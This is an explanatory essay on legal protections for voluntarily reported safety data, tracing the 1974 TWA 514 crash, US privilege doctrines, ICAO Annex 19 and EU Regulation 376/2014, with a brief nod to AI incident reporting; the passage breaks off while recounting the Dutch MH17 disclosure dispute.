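# Legal privileges for voluntarily reported safety data in aviation, medicine and AI

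## What a safety-data privilege blocks, and why ordinary law does not

A safety-data privilege is a right to refuse to hand over a safety report, or to testify about it, in a legal proceeding. Legislatures create these privileges because pilots, nurses and engineers often notice a hazard before it hurts anyone, but may keep quiet if their report could be used as evidence against them or their employer. The best-known examples cover aviation and American health care. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe proposals to model AI incident reporting on aviation's system.

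Privilege is only one of several protections a reporter might get, and people often assume it covers more than it does. A near miss from 1974 helps show how these protections differ.

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance and narrowly missed a Virginia mountaintop. The pilots realised how close they had come only after landing (Jackman, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*, 2016). They reported that the approach chart was ambiguous through United's new internal programme for reporting hazards anonymously. United warned its other pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also learned of the incident. But there was no accepted way to get such a warning quickly to pilots outside the airline (NASA, *From There to Here, With Your Support*, 1996). Six weeks after the near miss, on 1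 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit the mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet too early (*Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974*, 1975).

### Five parties who want the same report

If the United pilots had signed their report, a dead passenger's family would have wanted it after the crash, to show that the FAA already knew about the chart. A prosecutor might have wanted it to see whether anyone had been criminally careless. The FAA could have treated it as a confession and gone after the pilots' licences, and United could have disciplined them. A journalist would have wanted to print it. Any law that promises to protect such a report should be tested against each of these five uses separately, because a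 law that stops one may do nothing about the other four.

The family's lawyers would rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testimony. Admissibility determines whether the judge or jury may consider a document at trial. A lawyer who can read a report but not show it to the jury still learns whom to question and what to ask. In 1987 Congress barred courts from admitting into evidence the surveys of dangerous roads that states compile to get federal repair money. Some state courts then held that plaintiffs could still demand the surveys in discovery, so Congress amended the law in 1991 to block that as well. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) recounts this history. Even a bar on both discovery and admission leaves the family free to sue. FHWA, the federal highway agency, says in *Protection of Data from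 Discovery & Admission into Evidence* that the protection for its own data is not "an outright bar to litigation".

The journalist has no lawsuit and so cannot use discovery, but can send the FAA a freedom-of-information request. A disclosure exemption lets a public body refuse such a request, but it does not by itself block discovery. After a Comair aircraft crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, plaintiffs asked for safety reports from the airline's voluntary reporting programme. Comair objected, citing a federal statute that limits what the FAA may release to the public. *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (Nemsick, 2008) explains that the argument failed because giving the reports to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order was not a release to the "general public". The FAA's regulations also allowed disclosure for a criminal investigation,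 so the family and the prosecutor could each still seek reports that the law kept from the journalist.

A regulator is a harder case, because the FAA has to read the report to fix the chart. The usual answer is a use restriction, which lets an authority see information but bars it from using it for stated purposes, such as punishment. Another is a waiver of sanction, a promise not to penalise a reported violation, although the violation may still go on the pilot's record. The FAA combined similar protections after the TWA crash. In 1975 it announced a confidential, non-punitive reporting programme with immunity provisions, but had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect the reports.

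None of this necessarily binds the employer. An airline that receives the report directly can still sack the pilot unless the law or an agreement with its staff forbids it.

These promises also usually exclude some of what a person might confess. Aviation authorities commonly follow a policy called just culture, under which they do not punish honest mistakes but do punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The policy would protect a crew that misread an ambiguous chart, but not one that knowingly flew below the minimum altitude to save ten minutes. Somebody has to decide which of the two happened, often with the report as the main evidence.

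### The report and the facts in it

A privilege covers a report but not the events it describes. American law drew this distinction for lawyers' files long before anyone applied it to safety data, and the leading statement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn's general counsel had sent employees a questionnaire about suspected illegal payments, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court protected the answers but left the authorities free to question the same employees, some 25 of whom they had already interviewed. They could ask an employee what he had paid and to whom, but not what he had told the lawyer. The Court reasoned that this left the government no worse off than if the employees had never spoken to counsel.

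People still misunderstand the distinction. McGuireWoods, in *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), describes a former deputy sheriff who quoted the Court's line about facts when she asked for the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. That line did not entitle her to the notes, because they were the lawyer's even though they recorded facts.

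Applied to safety data, the distinction produces the independent-source rule, under which litigants can still prove the facts in a protected report with evidence obtained elsewhere. In *Pierce County*, that evidence could even be another copy of the same document. Clementina Guillen-Alejandre died in a car accident at an intersection in Washington state in July 1996. The county had already been refused federal money to improve the intersection, and a second request succeeded three weeks after her death. Her family wanted the records of earlier accidents there. The U.S. Supreme Court read the statute to protect an accident report in the public works department's files if the department had collected it for the funding application, but not the sheriff's own copy, made for ordinary police purposes. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress had shown no intent to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the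 federal programme had never existed.

The rule lets a plaintiff look for the facts elsewhere but does not guarantee that there is anything to find. Kentucky's highest court has held that a hospital's root cause analysis (a study of why something went wrong) stays privileged even when the patient cannot get the facts from the medical record, according to Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports*. In the United near miss, a family could have questioned the pilots under oath. When the report is the only record and the witnesses have forgotten or left, the distinction between a report and its facts will not help a plaintiff much.

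### Why existing doctrines leave the report exposed

Companies already have two strong ways to keep documents out of a lawsuit, and safety reports fit neither of them well.

Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn*, employees wrote to the company's top lawyer on their superiors' instructions, knowing that the questions were about legal trouble, and the company kept the answers secret. A pilot who tells the safety department about a bad chart is not asking for legal advice. An airline could route every report through its lawyers, but it would generally lose the privilege by sharing a report with outsiders, and the United report was valuable because people outside United needed to hear about it.

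Under the federal rule, work-product protection covers documents "prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial". An opponent may still obtain them if it has a substantial need for them and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship, though courts guard the lawyer's own opinions more closely. The larger problem is that a near miss has no victim, so nobody expects a lawsuit when the report is written. Marine Link, a shipping trade outlet, warns that an officer's near-miss report might be discoverable years later, when a similar accident does hurt someone. This gap is large because most of the useful information comes from incidents that hurt no one. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

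Judges tried to close the gap themselves with the self-critical analysis privilege, which began with the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970). Frank Bredice had died in the hospital, and the administrator of his estate sued and asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. The hospital's letters to its insurer were protected as work product because the hospital had sent them after the suit began. Protecting the minutes required a new justification. Judge Corcoran reasoned that doctors would not criticise a colleague if their words could be used in a malpractice suit, that discovery would end such meetings, and that patients in general had an overwhelming interest in their continuing. The protection was qualified, so a plaintiff who showed extraordinary circumstances could still get the minutes. The opinion mentions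 testimony from only one doctor, which is thin support for a prediction about a whole profession.

The next year the judge in *Gillman v. United States* called the problem a "dilemma of both sides being right". In medicine, legislatures mostly resolved it in the hospitals' favour. By 1995 most states protected medical peer review by statute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). The District of Columbia turned *Bredice* into a statute, which a federal court quoted in *Spinks v. Children's Hospital National Medical Center* (1989). It blocks both discovery and admission of a committee's minutes and findings in any "civil or administrative proceeding". This covers an injured patient's lawsuit and a regulator's hearing, but not a criminal trial. The statute also does not protect patients' primary health records or, more surprisingly, the statements that people submit to the committee.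 The privilege would therefore cover a committee's discussion of an error but not the written account a nurse gave it.

Outside medicine, no statute supported the doctrine, and in 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court weakened the case for it in a dispute unrelated to safety. Rosalie Tung, denied tenure at the University of Pennsylvania, alleged discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates such charges, demanded the confidential peer reviews in her file and in those of five men. In *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the Court unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for the reviews. Congress had extended discrimination law to universities in 1972 and given the agency access to any relevant evidence, with no exception for peer review, so the Court declined to create one. It also worried that publishers,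 musicians and law firms could all make the same claim. In addressing the university's separate constitutional argument, the Court doubted that disclosure would have a chilling effect, since some reviewers might become less frank but others might support their judgments with specific examples.

Two years later, the Ninth Circuit considered the doctrine in a safety case, *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship in Hawaii, badly injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil from a leaking mooring device and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company handed over heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings, the trial court shielded the rest, and Dowling lost before a jury. The Ninth Circuit threw out the verdict and refused any privilege for voluntary, routine reviews made before an accident. The judges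 thought companies would "rarely, if ever" cut back on such reviews, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. Carmakers had kept testing for safety even after a notorious internal memo cost Ford enormous punitive damages. The judges also doubted that safety reviews were usually confidential, since identifying hazards does little good if the crew isn't told about them. And they saw nothing unfair in making a company produce self-criticism that no government had forced it to write.

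They weighed this against what Dowling stood to lose. The minutes could show what the company knew about the leak, whether it considered the leak dangerous, and whether it assigned anyone to fix it, which is most of what Dowling would need to prove negligence.

The Ninth Circuit called it "perverse" to assume that fear of a lawsuit would inhibit reviews meant to prevent lawsuits. It treated investigations after an accident differently, because fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle those. A near miss falls between the two, because something has gone wrong but nobody is hurt and no claim is expected. The Supreme Court had taken the risk of inhibition more seriously in *Upjohn*. The government argued there that companies would consult lawyers anyway, out of fear of liability, and the Court replied that the investigations might still happen but their depth and quality would suffer. *Upjohn*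 seems the better guide to individual reporters, because a shipping line's good reasons for holding a safety meeting do not give a particular sailor a reason to admit there to having left oil on the deck.

The doctrine has survived in some courts. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), Judge Burroughs applied it to a tanker owner's investigation of a collision with a lobster boat, while conceding that the privilege was "not yet clearly established". The owner still had to hand over the facts its investigators had considered, and witnesses had to give their own opinions about the collision. In *Ali v. Long Creek Youth Development Ctr* (2019), state officials cited that decision to another federal court, which found "scant support" for the privilege. McGuireWoods, in *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the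 Sewers* (2026), calls broad versions of such privileges "urban myths" outside a few narrow fields, mostly medical.

A company lawyer therefore cannot honestly promise an employee that a safety report will stay out of court. The privilege is highly uncertain, and the Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

### The bargain in a statute

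If judges will not create a reliable privilege, a legislature has to. Under a statutory privilege, courts give up some evidence so that more people will report hazards. The highway law arose from states' reluctance to search for dangerous roads. They told the Department of Transportation that a diligent search would increase their liability for accidents at places they had identified but not yet repaired. By 1983 the department thought this reluctance was undermining the programme, and it asked for legislation.

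A safety-data privilege harms nobody when the protected report would not have existed without it. But when people would have written the report anyway, as the *Dowling* judges expected of safety committees, the plaintiff loses evidence and the public gains nothing.

The case for a privilege depends on two claims about how people behave. One is that people report less when they fear their reports will be used in legal proceedings. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded reports from discovery, though they might not act as they predicted. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, in which case information is lost before anyone decides whether to report it.

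The other claim is that somebody acts on the reports once they arrive. The United near miss shows that this may not happen. United's pilots reported the incident under their employer's promise of anonymity, without a statutory privilege. Their colleagues heard about it and the FAA knew, but there was no way to tell TWA's pilots, and a privilege would not have provided one.

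## The international aviation standard: ICAO Annex 19

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets common rules for international aviation. It has 193 member states, and a Council of 36 of them adopts its standards. Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, covers safety management. It requires every member to run a voluntary reporting system and to protect what people report. It applies to more countries than any other rule on safety data, but a pilot usually cannot rely on it in court.

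### How far the annex binds a state

ICAO's *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016) contains both Standards and Recommended Practices. States undertake to conform to the Standards, which use the word "shall", but only to try to conform to the Recommended Practices, which use "should".

A state can opt out of even a Standard. It does not need ICAO's permission, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to notify ICAO of any difference, whether its own rule is stricter, works in another way, protects less or does not exist. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) calls this "conditional binding force", meaning that a Standard binds a state except where it has filed a difference. The same document acknowledges that states' notifications are often late or out of date, so the filed differences are a poor guide to which countries protect reports.

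Amendment 2 became applicable on 26 November 2026. It rewrites much of the annex but hardly changes the protection of reports. The main rules moved from section 5.3 to section 5.4, and Appendix 3, which contains the details, is almost unchanged. Other changes matter more because they widen access to reports. The authorities that run a state's safety programme must now contribute to the state's safety data and have access to it, where ICAO previously only recommended access. States must also help the industry share safety information, provided that measures are in place to ensure people use it only for safety. The old rule on sharing did not apply where it conflicted with national law.

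### What the annex protects

The annex covers "safety data", the facts collected from sources such as reports, inspections and flight monitoring, and "safety information", the results of analysing those facts. A Standard requires states to protect data from voluntary reporting systems. ICAO only recommends that they protect data from mandatory systems, under which the law requires people to report certain events.

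ICAO does not explain the difference in the annex. The likely reason is that a voluntary reporter can keep quiet, whereas a mandatory reporter who keeps quiet breaks the law. The *Information Protection Toolkit* (2017) from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety group, adds that mandatory systems receive large numbers of reports and that the authority's investigations may lead to punishment. But it also notes that airlines have found crews under-report collision-avoidance alerts and ground-proximity warnings in both voluntary and mandatory systems, which suggests that a legal duty may not be enough. People outside the cockpit do not always know that an alarm has sounded, so a crew afraid of punishment can stay silent in either system. The foundation considers these alerts the strongest case for protecting some mandatory reports too.

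Annex 19 protects the "sources" of the data, which include organisations such as airlines as well as individuals such as pilots. Appendix 3 requires states to ensure that nobody uses the data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees, operational personnel or organisations. States must also prevent public disclosure of the data and its use for any purpose other than maintaining or improving safety.

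The protection in Annex 19 is closer to a use restriction than to a privilege. In Appendix 3, ICAO uses the word "privileged" only for workplace recordings, such as cockpit voice recordings. ICAO lets states choose the legal means of protection, so one country might let an airline refuse to produce a report while another limits how a court may use it.

States can always use a report to take preventive, corrective or remedial action that safety requires. Under this rule, the FAA could have used the United crew's 1974 report to correct the approach chart. It could presumably also have sent the crew for retraining, or grounded them until they completed it. The annex does not say when a remedy becomes a penalty, and the difference may not matter to a pilot who loses a month of flying.

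### The exceptions and the balancing test

A competent authority decides whether an exception applies. Each state designates its own authority, which may be a court or an aviation body, and can designate different ones for different kinds of case. Appendix 3 lists three grounds for releasing a report.

The conduct exception applies when the facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity, as national law defines them, may have caused the event. "May have" is a low threshold. The authority does not have to weigh other interests against disclosure, and the wording does not require it to read the report first. Because the exception covers criminal activity, the protection also depends on each country's criminal code. Where ordinary carelessness that endangers an aircraft is a crime, an honest mistake could fall within the exception, which just culture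 is supposed to prevent.

The justice exception is harder to satisfy. The authority must review the data and find that release is "necessary for the proper administration of justice". It must then find that the benefits of release outweigh the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the future collection and availability of safety data. Effects abroad matter because states share safety information on agreed terms, and a country that allows reports to be used in its courts may receive less from others.

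The safety exception uses the same two steps, but release must be necessary for maintaining or improving safety. The exception would have mattered in 1974 if the only way to warn TWA's crews had been to publish the United report itself.

The authority also considers whether the source consents. If it allows a report into legal or disciplinary proceedings, it must impose what ICAO calls authoritative safeguards, such as a protective order, a closed hearing, private review by the judge or the removal of names.

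The balancing test has a weakness that these safeguards don't fix. The authority must weigh a particular litigant's specific reasons for wanting a report against a prediction about how unnamed pilots will behave in future. Releasing one report will seldom change their behaviour much, so an authority that judges each case separately can keep finding release justified until pilots have good reason to stop reporting.

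An earlier version of these rules, ICAO's *Legal Guidance for the Protection of Information*, was weaker in most respects. It appeared as Attachment E to Annex 13, the annex on accident investigation, after ICAO's Assembly noted that many countries' laws might not protect safety information adequately. States could adapt or ignore it, and it used "should" throughout. It applied to systems set up for the "sole purpose of improving aviation safety" and treated mandatory and voluntary reports alike. It was meant to prevent proceedings against operational personnel, such as pilots, controllers and mechanics, but did not mention their employers.

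In 2016 ICAO turned guidance like that in Attachment E into the Standards of Appendix 3, which became applicable in 2019 and gave States a firmer duty to protect reports. The new text extended protection to organisations and counted the staff of aircraft designers and manufacturers as operational personnel. It also broadened the conduct exception, which made it easier for prosecutors to obtain reports. Under Attachment E, the suspected conduct had to involve an intent to cause damage or knowledge that damage would probably result. Appendix 3 dropped that requirement and added criminal activity. It also added a separate safety exception, although Attachment E had already accepted public disclosure where necessary to correct unsafe conditions.

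### The Halifax cockpit recording

ICAO has a web page for collecting decisions by competent authorities, but it lists none. One of the fullest public examples of the balancing comes from Canada and concerns a cockpit voice recording from an accident investigation rather than a voluntary report.

On 29 March 2015 an Air Canada flight from Toronto struck the ground while trying to land at Halifax in a snowstorm. It was carrying 133 passengers and five crew, and 25 people went to hospital. Some of the passengers brought a class action against the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others. Airbus asked for the cockpit recording to help its defence. The Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that had investigated the accident, held the only copy and refused to release it. The airline and the pilots also opposed releasing it.

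The Canadian courts decided this dispute under a Canadian statute, and Annex 19 would not have governed it. Once a state opens an accident investigation under Annex 13, that annex, rather than Appendix 3 to Annex 19, protects the investigation's records, including cockpit recordings and witnesses' statements to the investigators. Under the Canadian statute, nobody has to produce a cockpit recording unless a court or coroner finds that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. That test is close to the justice exception in Annex 19, so the case shows how a judge might apply the exception.

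The Nova Scotia judge listened to the recording in private and ordered its release. York University's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (2021) notes that the release came with conditions, a safeguard of the kind Annex 19 calls for. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order 7–2 in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022).

The majority started from the position that the recording stays secret. Airbus had to show that it might contain relevant and probative evidence that was not available elsewhere. A judge should consider other ways of filling gaps in the evidence, such as refreshing the pilots' memories with the Board's report. The pilots' privacy weighs against disclosure, as does the risk to safety if crews talk less freely in the cockpit. The Nova Scotia judge found that he needed the recording to fill gaps in the pilots' evidence about what had caused the accident.

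Justices Côté and Brown agreed with much of this test but thought the judge had misapplied it. He had given weight to the case being a class action, and he had ordered release because the recording would make the evidence more complete. They would have sent the matter to a different judge. The majority accepted that class actions deserve no special weight but did not think the point had changed the outcome.

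The Supreme Court of Canada also treated the weighing as a matter of discretion. An appeal court should therefore not interfere unless the judge made a legal error, made a clear and serious factual error, or abused that discretion, so the first judge's decision will usually stand. A pilot cannot know that decision in advance, and the US Supreme Court criticized this kind of uncertainty in *Upjohn*.

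The result does not transfer directly to voluntary reports. A cockpit recorder runs regardless of the pilots' wishes, so releasing a recording may make crews more guarded but will not stop the next flight from being recorded. A voluntary report exists only because somebody chose to write it, so a judge deciding whether to release one should give more weight to the effect on future reporting. The plaintiff will also usually need the report less than Airbus needed the recording, unless its author has forgotten the event.

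### National courts and right-to-information laws

Annex 19 places duties on states, so a pilot whose report turns up in a lawsuit generally cannot invoke it unless domestic law has put it into effect. Under Appendix 3, states are to act "through national laws, regulations and policies", which takes time. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Adoption and Implementation of ICAO Annex 19 (Safety Management)* announces that the country has adopted Amendment 2, but sets out transitional arrangements until national regulations are updated.

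Some jurisdictions have passed laws to protect safety information. The examples ICAO gives its other members include the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 and several American statutes and regulations. The position elsewhere is less clear. At meetings in the Asia-Pacific region and the Americas in 2015 and 2016, aviation officials and companies told the Flight Safety Foundation that protecting information was still "a serious challenge" in many countries. Appendix 3 was not yet applicable then, so some of those countries may have improved their protections since.

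Right-to-information (or freedom-of-information) laws conflict more directly with the confidentiality of safety data. Appendix 3 requires states that have such laws to make an exception for voluntarily supplied safety data, but not for mandatory reports. An official who receives a journalist's request must follow the national statute. If that statute contains no suitable exception, or overrides other laws, a promise of confidentiality in aviation regulations may not prevent disclosure.

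Sri Lanka's *Designating Competent Authorities for the Protection and Disclosure of Safety Data* (2026) put this problem to the region's civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. Requests for disclosure can cover voluntary reports, airlines' internal safety records, flight data and accident files. A state has to work out which law prevails, and then who decides. Sri Lanka wants an independent decision-maker with legal authority, knowledge of aviation safety and access to technical expertise. That combination may be hard to find, because an independent information commission may know little about aviation, and an aviation regulator may have to decide whether to release evidence of its own failures.

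Sri Lanka reports that some countries rely mainly on aviation law, while others combine it with exemptions, balancing tests or review by judges. It recommends none of these approaches and gives no example of a leaked report. The paper shows that governments find the rule difficult to apply, but it does not establish how often reporters have been harmed as a result.

### The five-party test

Suppose the United pilots had filed their report in a country that followed Annex 19 exactly.

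Under Annex 19, a journalist would not get a voluntary report, because the country's right-to-information law would contain an exception for such reports. The airline could not use the report to discipline the crew unless an exception applied. Annex 19 also requires an airline's safety policy to say which behaviour is unacceptable and when disciplinary action will not follow, but the airline writes that policy itself. The annex mostly concerns the systems that states set up, so it is less clear how far it covers a report that never leaves an airline's own files.

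The regulator could read the report and act on it, but could not use it in proceedings against the pilots' licences unless an exception applied. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) helps a little by turning a recommendation into a Standard. States must now set out when an airline may resolve certain safety events internally, to the authority's satisfaction.

To obtain the report, the family of a dead passenger would have to persuade the competent authority that justice required its release and that its value outweighed the damage to future reporting. The family would probably fail if the pilots could still remember the approach. A prosecutor would need only facts that reasonably indicated that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime might have caused the near miss. In that case, the authority would not have to consider whether releasing the report might discourage future reporting.

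## The European Union's rules: Regulation 376/2014

The European Union protects aviation safety reports through *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which took effect on 15 November 2015. National authorities and airlines must follow the regulation even if their own parliament has passed nothing on the subject. European pilots can therefore cite it as law, while those relying on Annex 19 often have no law to cite. But the regulation leaves some of the most important questions to national law, including most of those about criminal trials.

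Regulation 376/2014 replaced a 2003 directive under which staff feared repercussions if they reported, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). In an opinion in *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2023), Advocate General Collins, an adviser to the EU's highest court, notes that national governments regretted the directive's lack of confidentiality and weak protection from judicial authorities. Some governments said that outsiders had obtained information simply by asking for it.

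### One report, from the cockpit to the repository

If a crew at a European airline misreads an ambiguous chart and narrowly misses a mountain, as the United crew did in 1974, the captain must report it within 72 hours, because the event may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. Air traffic controllers, mechanics, aircraft designers and ground handlers have the same duty for events in their own work. The co-pilot must report only if the captain is unable to, but can otherwise file a voluntary report. Anyone who notices a hazard outside the mandatory categories, such as a confusing chart that nobody has misread yet, can also file one.

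Both kinds of report normally go to the airline first, which must appoint people to handle them independently. Those people may see the names, but other staff get a version with the names removed unless seeing them is "absolutely necessary" to investigate the event. Someone who does not trust the airline can send a voluntary report to the national authority instead, because every state must run its own voluntary reporting system.

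The airline must pass the captain's mandatory report to the national authority within 72 hours of learning of the event. It has to forward a voluntary report only if the report may involve a safety risk, and there is no fixed deadline for doing so, although a state can require airlines to forward every report. Companies certified by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, report to the agency instead. At a workshop for the Commission's evaluation, 14 of 39 participants from national authorities said their country's database did not distinguish between mandatory and voluntary reports. Reporters lose no protection as a result, because Articles 15 and 16 protect both kinds equally, whereas ICAO recommends but does not require protection for mandatory reports.

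The regulation requires reports in the national database to be "disidentified", meaning that they contain no personal details such as names or addresses. Anonymising a report also means removing any other detail that could reveal who was involved, including the airline's name. A disidentified report is much easier to trace than an anonymised one because its required fields include the date, the operator, the call sign, the aircraft's serial number and its last departure point. Anybody with that information and the airline's roster could quickly identify the captain.

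The national civil aviation authority and the country's accident investigators have full access to this database for their safety work. A state may also choose the aviation authority to run the database. After the TWA crash, the FAA had NASA collect reports so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to their regulator. EU law does not require that separation.

The report goes to the European Central Repository within 30 days. The repository held about 2.5 million reports by the end of 2019, and every aviation safety regulator and accident investigation authority in the Union can read it online. Names should have been removed by then, but the Commission found that personal data occasionally gets through because of data-entry mistakes.

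Manufacturers, airlines, researchers and foreign authorities can request information from the repository but cannot search it. They must state why they want the information, use it only for that purpose, and not pass it on without written consent. They get information unrelated to their own work only in aggregated or anonymised form, unless they justify in writing why they need more. Individual pilots and controllers can also request information, but only about their own operations. The public gets an annual safety review with aggregated figures, and states may also publish anonymised reports.

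This system addresses the failure of 1974, when the FAA knew about the chart but had no accepted way of warning other airlines quickly. An authority that finds a problem of interest to other member states must now tell them as soon as possible. The airline has 30 days to send the authority its preliminary analysis of any safety risk it identifies, and normally three months to finish the analysis. It must also tell its own staff what it has done. The authorities seem to be worse at replying. At another of the Commission's workshops, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was not clear what happened to reports after the authorities received them.

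### Article 15: safety purposes only

Article 15 requires states, companies and EASA to keep the details of reported events confidential. They may not release or use the details to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety. The Commission, EASA and the national authorities face similar limits when they analyse the repository together.

Two other provisions make it doubtful that Article 15 keeps reports out of every court, though read alone it seems to. An airline that gave a report to a dead passenger's family for a negligence claim would be releasing it to attribute liability, which the article appears to forbid. But Article 16(7) protects individuals against the use of reports in disciplinary and administrative proceedings, and invites states to extend that protection to civil and criminal ones. The invitation would be largely pointless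 if Article 15 already kept reports out of civil and criminal courts.

Article 15 also leaves in place a 2010 regulation on accident investigations. Under that regulation, a court or another national authority may release protected records about an accident or serious incident if the benefits outweigh the domestic and international harm to that investigation or future ones. It may release only what is strictly necessary. Canadian judges applied a similar test to the Halifax cockpit recording. Narrowly missing a mountain would probably count as a serious incident, so a family could request the records under this regulation. A report of a smaller hazard would not lead to an investigation, so the family would have to argue about Article 15 and national law instead.

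### Article 16: the people in the report

Article 16 protects the person who reports and anyone else named in the report. Paragraphs 1 to 4 set the rules for removing names. Under paragraph 5, states and EASA can still take any action necessary for safety. As under Annex 19, that could presumably include grounding the crew for retraining.

Paragraph 6 bars states from starting proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" breaches of the law that they know about only because somebody reported them. If radar also showed the aircraft below its minimum altitude, the state has another source and can proceed. Paragraph 7 still protects the crew in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Nobody may use the contents of the report against the reporter or the people it mentions, so the authority would have to prove its case from the radar. Together these paragraphs work much like the independent-source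 rule in American law.

Paragraph 8 lets states give people more protection than the EU rules do. Paragraph 9 bars employers from subjecting staff or contractors to "any prejudice" on the basis of information a reporter has supplied. That wording seems broad enough to cover a missed promotion as well as a dismissal. The paragraph also protects a colleague whom the reporter named, which matters because a pilot may be more reluctant to get a colleague dismissed than to admit their own mistake.

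The three protections in paragraphs 6, 7 and 9 do not apply in two situations, which paragraph 10 lists. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required, where that failure causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This test is harder to meet than the one in Annex 19, which requires only that the facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence may have caused the event. States can also choose to apply the bar in paragraph 6 without either exception.

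The European Parliament and Council also wrote just culture into the law. Their definition protects people from punishment for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. It does not cover conduct that falls short of a person's training without being grossly negligent, such as a careless error that a veteran captain's training should have prevented. Paragraph 10 protects the captain in that case, because ordinary carelessness is not one of its exceptions.

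Paragraph 11 requires each organisation to write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. Under paragraph 12, each state must appoint a body to oversee paragraphs 6, 9 and 11 and to hear complaints from staff. No one may penalise staff for complaining, and they can also complain to the Commission. The body advises other authorities on remedies and penalties, but the regulation does not empower it to order an airline to reinstate a pilot. Paragraph 13 requires states to report to the Commission every five years on how they have applied the article.

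These duties looked weaker in practice. The Commission's evaluation, which covered 2015 to 2019, found that only a limited number of states had appointed the complaints body, and the Commission opened infringement proceedings against some of the others. More states may have complied since then. Only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew of such a body in their own country, and a ban on retaliation does little for a pilot who doesn't know where to complain. Companies were writing the internal rules, but the Commission could not tell whether they followed them, and some participants described cases that appeared to contradict just culture directly.

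### What prosecutors keep

The bar on proceedings in Article 16(6) begins with the words "Without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". If a country makes it a crime to endanger an aircraft through ordinary carelessness, a prosecutor there may be able to charge a pilot for an honest mistake, even if nobody would have known about it without the pilot's report. The narrow wording of paragraph 10 does not help the pilot, because it limits the exceptions to the bar, and the bar does not apply to criminal law. The earlier *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) contained a similar reservation.

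Whether a charge can be brought and whether the report can be used to prove it are separate questions. Article 16(7) keeps the report out of a criminal trial only if the state has chosen to extend that protection to criminal proceedings. Article 15 forbids the aviation authority to release information to attribute blame, but the authority may face a demand for it under national criminal procedure.

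Article 15(4) addresses this conflict by requiring states to ensure that their aviation and judicial authorities cooperate through "advance administrative arrangements". These should balance the proper administration of justice against the continued supply of safety information. In principle, the two sides agree before an accident on when a prosecutor may have a report, so that they do not have to argue about it afterwards, while the public is grieving.

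The Commission found some type of arrangement in only seven member states. It blamed a lack of guidance and resources, and the fact that the arrangements were optional, although the provision uses the word "shall". The Commission also said that, on the information available, authorities had used the repository strictly for safety. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what prosecutors do, because a prosecutor who wants a name would go to the airline.

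In a footnote, Collins reads Article 15(4) more protectively, taking "the administration of justice" to mean prosecutions for wilful misconduct or the kind of serious disregard described in Article 16(10). On that reading, a prosecutor pursuing ordinary carelessness could not use an advance arrangement to get the report. But an Advocate General's opinion is not binding, and the Court did not address the point in its judgment.

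### The MH17 reports

That case arose from the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, which killed 298 people. Two Dutch media companies, RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws, wanted to find out what their government had known beforehand about the safety of Ukrainian airspace. In January 2018 they made a freedom-of-information request for documents including the 2014 reports about Ukraine in ECCAIRS, the software that runs the national databases and the European repository.

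The Dutch infrastructure minister found three such reports in the national database and refused to release them. The minister did not check whether other countries had filed more. (Collins counts two reports, perhaps because RTL had by then narrowed its case to the period before the crash.) The minister argued that Regulation 376/2014 displaced the Dutch freedom-of-information law, and that only the interested parties on the EU's list could have the information, for safety purposes. On review, the minister added that the Dutch Aviation Act also kept the reports from the public.

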